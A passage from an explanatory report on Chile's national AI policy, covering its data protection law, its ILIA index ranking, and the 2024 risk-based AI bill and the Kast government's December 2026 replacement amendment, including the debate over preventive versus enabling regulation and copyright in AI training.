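The partners then planned to extend the course to as many as 26 universities between 2026 and 2029, and to train 75 lecturers in the first year. Six universities had joined by 29 January 2026. The Kodea Foundation provides most of the money, while MinCiencia coordinates and supervises. This arrangement may make the course less vulnerable to budget cuts, but it leaves a national programme dependent on a private donor.

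### Personal data

The policy commits the government to helping implement new data protection rules and adapt them to new technology. Chile enacted the rules in 2024 as Law 21.719, which reforms the 1999 act and provides for a Personal Data Protection Agency, the single authority the earlier law lacked. The law was due to take effect in December 2026, but whether it did is unconfirmed.

It is hard to credit the action plan with this law, since UNESCO was already urging the government to speed up the bill in 2023. But the law should strengthen the policy and Circular 711, which both contain instructions to follow the data protection rules in force. Because Congress amended the 1999 act instead of writing a separate one, those instructions will cover the stricter rules without redrafting.

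### Chile's place in the Latin American AI Index

In October 2026 Chile ranked first in ILIA for the fourth year running, with 71.4 points, ahead of Brazil and Uruguay. *Chile lidera por cuarto año índice latinoamericano de IA* (Corvalán, 2026) also reported large gaps with European and Asian countries in infrastructure, research and adoption, and the index's warning that AI strategies were advancing faster than their funding. The index's executive secretary, Antonia Moreno, pointed to gaps in education compared with Singapore (Cooperativa.cl, *Vanguardia chilena en IA bajo examen*, 2026).

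ILIA covers 19 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean. It compares their conditions for AI, such as internet speed, data and trained people, as well as their research, innovation and adoption. It also considers governance, including whether a country has an AI strategy and helps set international standards.

This makes the ranking weak evidence that the policy works, since a country gets credit for having a policy whether or not it changes anything. Chile also ranked first in 2023, before the update, and some of its strengths, such as fast internet and established computing degrees, owe more to years of investment by telecoms companies and universities. A better test would compare Chile's progress before and after the policy with that of a similar country without one. The 2024 policy cites a ranking from 2023, two years after the first policy, so that ranking can't serve as a baseline.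 CENIA also has an interest in the result, since it produces the index and is the ministry's partner in several of the plan's projects.

ILIA's detailed results are more useful than Chile's rank. The index still listed business adoption among the country's weaknesses two years after the 2024 launch, when Etcheverry said that 35% of large Chilean companies and 24% of micro-enterprises were incorporating AI.

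### After the change of government

President José Antonio Kast's government took office in March 2026. In August its science minister, Ximena Lincolao, set out six priorities for 2026–2030 and was preparing a new AI bill. *Ministerio de Ciencia fija seis ejes para 2026-2030* (Arriaza, 2026) quoted her as saying that Chile must create with AI as well as consume it. No published decision to keep, change or drop the 2024 action plan has been found.

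Some of the plan's work would suit the new minister, who accepted in an interview that AI will increase unemployment and put her hopes in training (Gómez, 2026, *Ximena Lincolao*). The previous government left five official job profiles for AI work, from programmer to ethics auditor, which colleges and training programmes can build courses around. It also added AI content to training grants that reached about 2,000 unemployed people.

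The policy itself was still in force in April 2026, when Guerra described it to Congress as the state's current approach. But the deadlines are in the action plan, not the decree, so the new government could let the plan lapse without repealing anything.

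## The AI bill, from the 2024 proposal to the 2026 rewrite

The 2024 policy commits the government to promoting a comprehensive regulatory framework for AI systems. A decree can't impose duties on companies, so the framework had to come from Congress, and the Boric government sent Congress a bill five days after presenting the policy. *Ley de inteligencia artificial* (Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara, 2025), a study for the Catholic University of Chile, traces the bill directly to that commitment, which appears in the policy's governance and ethics axis.

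### Two bills become one

Congress already had an AI bill, Boletín 15869-19, which eight deputies had filed on 24 April 2023 to regulate AI, robotics and related technologies. Facultad de Medicina UC's *Ficha Legislativa* (2023) lists members of five parties, from the Christian Democrats to the Communists, and two independents as sponsors. They wanted a single coherent statute on developing, selling and using AI. It would cover civil liability, consumer protection and intellectual property, as well as AI in criminal law, education and culture.

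Eleven ministries backed the government's own bill, Boletín 16821-19. It began its passage on 7 May 2024, according to the Supreme Court's opinion on the bill (Poder Judicial, 2024). Congress merged it with the deputies' bill, which was still in the Chamber of Deputies' committee on the future and science. Most of the later argument has been about the government's text.

### How the government's bill works

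The bill regulates uses of AI. Article 6 sorts every use into one of four levels of risk:

- **Unacceptable risk:** uses that are incompatible with fundamental rights. Nobody may distribute a system intended for such a use, put it on the market or put it into service.
- **High risk:** uses that pose a significant risk to fundamental rights, especially if the system fails or someone uses it improperly. This level covers autonomous systems and the safety components of products.
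- **Limited risk:** uses with a minor risk of manipulating, deceiving or misleading the people who interact with the system.
- **No evident risk:** all other uses.

The banned uses include social scoring, which rates people on their behaviour or characteristics, and harmful manipulation of behaviour. With narrow exceptions, the bill also bans real-time remote biometric recognition in public spaces, such as cameras that identify passers-by. According to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley* (2026), the stricter duties apply to AI in education, employment, health and public order. Providers, deployers, importers and distributors must meet these duties.

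Boric's science ministry maintained that the bill requires no permission in advance. A hospital, for example, could start using a diagnostic system without applying for a licence, but the system would have to meet the requirements for high-risk uses. The regulator, the Personal Data Protection Agency created by the 2024 data protection law, could audit high-risk systems and impose fines.

The maximum fine is 20,000 UTM, a Chilean unit of account that rises with inflation. In early December 2026 this was about 1.46 billion pesos, or US$1.4 million. A fine of that size would hurt most Chilean firms but hardly affect a global technology company. The European Union's AI Act allows fines for banned practices of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

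Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Con enfoque basado en riesgos gobierno presenta proyecto de ley* (2024) reported that, at the launch in May 2024, the government also promised smaller companies priority access to supervised test spaces and the chance to take part in a technical advisory council on AI. The government drew on European rules and on principles from UNESCO and the OECD, to different degrees in different parts of the bill.

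| Part of the bill | 2024 policy | UNESCO | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding principles | Much the same list | Similar principles in the Recommendation | Similar principles, from the EU's 2019 expert group |
| Four risk levels | None | No fixed levels | The model for the bill |
| Banned uses | None | Opposes social scoring and mass surveillance | Bans similar practices, with exceptions |
| Duties for high-risk uses | General minimum requirements | Suggested impact assessments in fields like health and justice | The model for the bill |
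| Supervising body | None | Suggested an independent body | Requires national authorities |
| Test spaces (sandboxes) | Dropped from the 2021 version | Recommended | Requires them, with priority for small firms |
| Fines | None | Suggested clear liability for harm | Much higher ceilings |

The risk levels therefore come from the EU, and neither the policy nor UNESCO's advice required them. Both UNESCO and the EU support the bans.

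### From the Chamber to the Senate

The Chamber's committee heard more than 35 people and organisations in 2023 and 2024. Amazon and others found the definitions of unacceptable and high risk too broad. The Council for Transparency warned of overlaps with existing law and of needless restrictions on systems already in use. Other critics pointed out that the data protection agency would gain wide new powers without a clear increase in its budget. The bill also had obvious drafting faults, such as defining emotion recognition systems and then never mentioning them again.

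The government amended its own bill five times. The bill entered the Chamber with 32 permanent articles in ten titles and reached the Senate with 18 in six titles. The Chamber also removed the technical advisory council, which eliminated the role promised to small firms. The bill was in the Senate by December 2025, three months before Boric left office.

President Kast's government wanted a different law. In August 2026 its science minister, Ximena Lincolao, called Boric's bill "incongruous". T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026) reported her comment and that a replacement amendment was expected within days. Such an amendment replaces the whole text of a bill but keeps its place in the procedure, so the government would not have to start again in the Chamber. The ministry then announced the text for the end of September, but missed that date too.

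The Senate's committee on future challenges stopped waiting on 26 October, when its five members voted unanimously for Boric's bill "in general", meaning that they agreed to legislate on the subject. Gandolfi (2026), in *Ley de IA en Chile*, warned against mistaking this for agreement on the bill's duties. He is right, because the senators knew a rewrite was coming and could support having a law without supporting the four risk levels. The committee provisionally set a deadline of 4 December for proposing amendments.

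### The replacement amendment

The government filed its amendment on Friday 4 December, the last day. Olmos and Rivera (2026) describe it in *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA* as an enabling framework law that would let people and companies develop, use and adopt AI without prior authorisation. The amendment focuses on the state and leaves penalties to sectoral and general laws. Minister Lincolao told them that it enshrines "the freedom to innovate".

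The promise of no prior authorisation changes less than it seems to, because Boric's ministry had said that its own bill didn't require it either. In October, Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026) reported that the amendment would have no risk levels, which is a bigger change. The bans are the top risk level in Boric's bill, so removing the levels also removes the bans unless Congress writes them back separately.

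Leaving penalties to other laws would make the consequences of a bad system depend on where it is used. A misleading shop chatbot would fall under consumer law, and a discriminatory hiring tool under labour law. This works where those laws already cover the harm and someone enforces them. Real-time face recognition on the street is a harder case, because no sector regulator is obviously responsible for it.

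Cooperativa's *“Pasada de máquina” de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026) reported that an earlier draft had met technical, legal and fiscal objections from the ministry that handles the president's business with Congress, the president's advisers and the finance ministry. The fiscal objection was to 100% accelerated depreciation, a tax break that would let technology companies deduct the full cost of an asset from their taxable income at once, instead of spreading the deduction over the years they use it. The state would collect less tax in the early years. Olmos and Rivera list tax incentives among the matters left for the debate, so the objectors seem to have at least delayed the measure.

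### The case for an enabling law

Lincolao rejects the idea that Chile must choose between innovation and safety. In her interview with Gómez, she argued that the debate needed a different tone because fear paralyses. She wants to enable development, testing and experimentation at every level, and warned that a country that only observes becomes a passenger. Her government looks to the United States and Singapore, which it sees as encouraging investment, whereas it sees Europe as concentrating on risks and prohibitions.

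The wording of Boric's bill gives her argument some support. Article 6 defines "use" to include developing, testing and validating a system, so a university team building a diagnostic tool could face high-risk duties before it had used the tool on any patient or knew whether it worked. A large company can pay lawyers to deal with that uncertainty, but a small Chilean start-up may drop the project.

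Amunátegui and colleagues make a more detailed case against risk categories. They compare a framework law on AI to a framework law on electricity or mathematics, because the danger depends on what people do with the technology. The same technology raises questions of consumer law in a customer-service chatbot and of medical liability in surgery. Health, banking and transport already have their own rules, which a general law could contradict, leaving regulators unsure who is in charge. They also doubt that Chile has enough trained people to supervise high-risk systems. Companies that couldn't afford to comply might not declare that they use AI.

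The electricity comparison is somewhat unfair to the bill, because Article 6 classifies uses and would already put the shop's chatbot and the surgeon's tool at different levels. General-purpose models are a harder problem, since they can serve thousands of uses their developers never planned. The bill's critics had raised this in the Chamber, and sorting uses into levels doesn't settle how to divide the duty between the developer and the hospital.

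Amunátegui and colleagues want Congress to adapt the laws of each sector, starting with consumer relations, motor vehicles and medical devices. Every model would have to be built to general technical standards for things such as data quality and traceability, and the civil courts would decide who pays for harm. A company certified to a recognised standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI, would be legally presumed to have taken due care. This would reward good engineering, but an injured person would have to overcome the presumption in court.

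Their proposals overlap with Lincolao's plan, but they don't favor light regulation in every case. They want the state to register the AI systems it uses and to have each one audited before it helps allocate any resources. They would also write duties of care for developers into law, so an amendment without such duties would only partly follow their advice.

### The case for preventive duties

Boric's science ministry argued that AI needed regulation because it was spreading in key sectors and threatened fundamental rights. It also wanted rules that promoted safe innovation and matched international standards. The practical argument for acting in advance is that compensation often comes too late. If an algorithm wrongly refuses someone a benefit, a court can award them money, but only after they have gone months without it.

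Amunátegui and colleagues also acknowledge that digital harm is often spread over so many people that each loses too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile, and that often nobody has legal standing to sue. This is one of the best arguments for the model they reject, because a regulator with power to audit could find the fault without waiting for a plaintiff.

Claimants also need evidence, and they will struggle to show what went wrong if the developer never had to keep records of the training data or tests. People may not even know that an algorithm was involved. UNESCO's assessors found in 2023 that Chilean law did not require companies or public bodies to tell them. Even a system that relies on the courts therefore needs disclosure and record-keeping duties that apply before harm occurs.

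Outside experts made a similar point when the government announced its change of course, warning in *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno* (Corvalán, 2026) that the challenge would be to cut bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected. A law of flexible principles also carries the risk that the principles are never put into practice.

Boric's bill would fine the operator, but Amunátegui and colleagues object that its risk system offers no way to repair the harm to the person affected. Preventive duties would therefore need to be accompanied by a workable way for that person to obtain compensation.

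The case for imposing duties before AI is used looks strongest for the state and for a few sensitive private uses, such as hiring and medical care. Even the academic critics of risk categories want audits before public bodies use AI, because it is harder to hold the state responsible afterwards. The evidence that Chile needs a special AI regulator is thinner for most other commercial uses. Europe's experience can't settle the question yet, because the EU had still not fully applied its AI Act at the end of 2025.

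### Does the amendment fit the policy?

The 2024 policy appears to still be in force, since there is no sign of a decree repealing it. Lincolao's ministry is therefore still responsible for coordinating a policy that the previous government wrote. Congress can pass a law that departs from the policy.

The policy prescribes no risk levels, bans no uses and creates no regulator, so the amendment can omit all three without contradicting the policy's wording. The amendment's focus on the state also fits the policy's plans for guidelines on public-sector AI and ethical terms in public purchasing.

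But the policy calls for a *comprehensive* framework that respects fundamental rights and sets minimum requirements such as transparency and accountability. Penalties spread across sectoral laws will be comprehensive only if those laws leave no important gaps. A transparency duty that no law enforces would be little stronger than the guideline already in the policy, so the final law would need to include minimum requirements and give somebody the power to enforce them.

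The amendment is closer in spirit to the 2021 policy, which was cautious about regulation. Experts in Chile had never fully abandoned that caution. The Senate's working group of more than 120 experts agreed in 2023 on regulating AI's fundamental principles, but the committee's report concluded that Chile wasn't ready for a framework law and recommended examining how AI affected existing laws. The group also discussed regulating the harm that AI causes instead of classifying its risks.

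Both governments nevertheless chose a framework law. If the Senate approves Kast's version, the bill must return to the Chamber, which passed a text based on risk levels. If the deputies reject the changes, a committee of both houses would have to look for a compromise.

### Training AI on protected works

The policy left open whether developers need permission to train models on copyrighted works. Developers copy huge numbers of texts, images and recordings for training, and asking every rights holder would be impractical for a small Chilean company. Writers and musicians can object that these companies use their work, without payment, to build products that may compete with them.

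Boric's bill addresses training AI on copyrighted work only indirectly, through its definition of an "incident". The definition covers deaths, serious damage to health, major disruption of public services and copyright infringement. The bill therefore treats infringement as serious, but the definition doesn't specify whether training on a published novel counts as infringement. Japan has changed its copyright law to allow training on protected material.

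Under Kast, the dispute first reached a critical point outside the AI bill. In July 2026 the finance minister, Jorge Quiroz, promised a third version of an article on AI and intellectual property in the government's omnibus reform, a large bill covering many subjects. El Mostrador's *La tercera vida de artículo sobre IA* (2026) reported serious doubts in the Senate's finance committee about whether the article belonged in that bill. The AI bill would suit the article better, because the committee on future challenges, which is handling the AI bill, could weigh an exception for training against developers' other duties. According to Olmos and Rivera, however, the December amendment leaves the use of protected works for Congress to debate.
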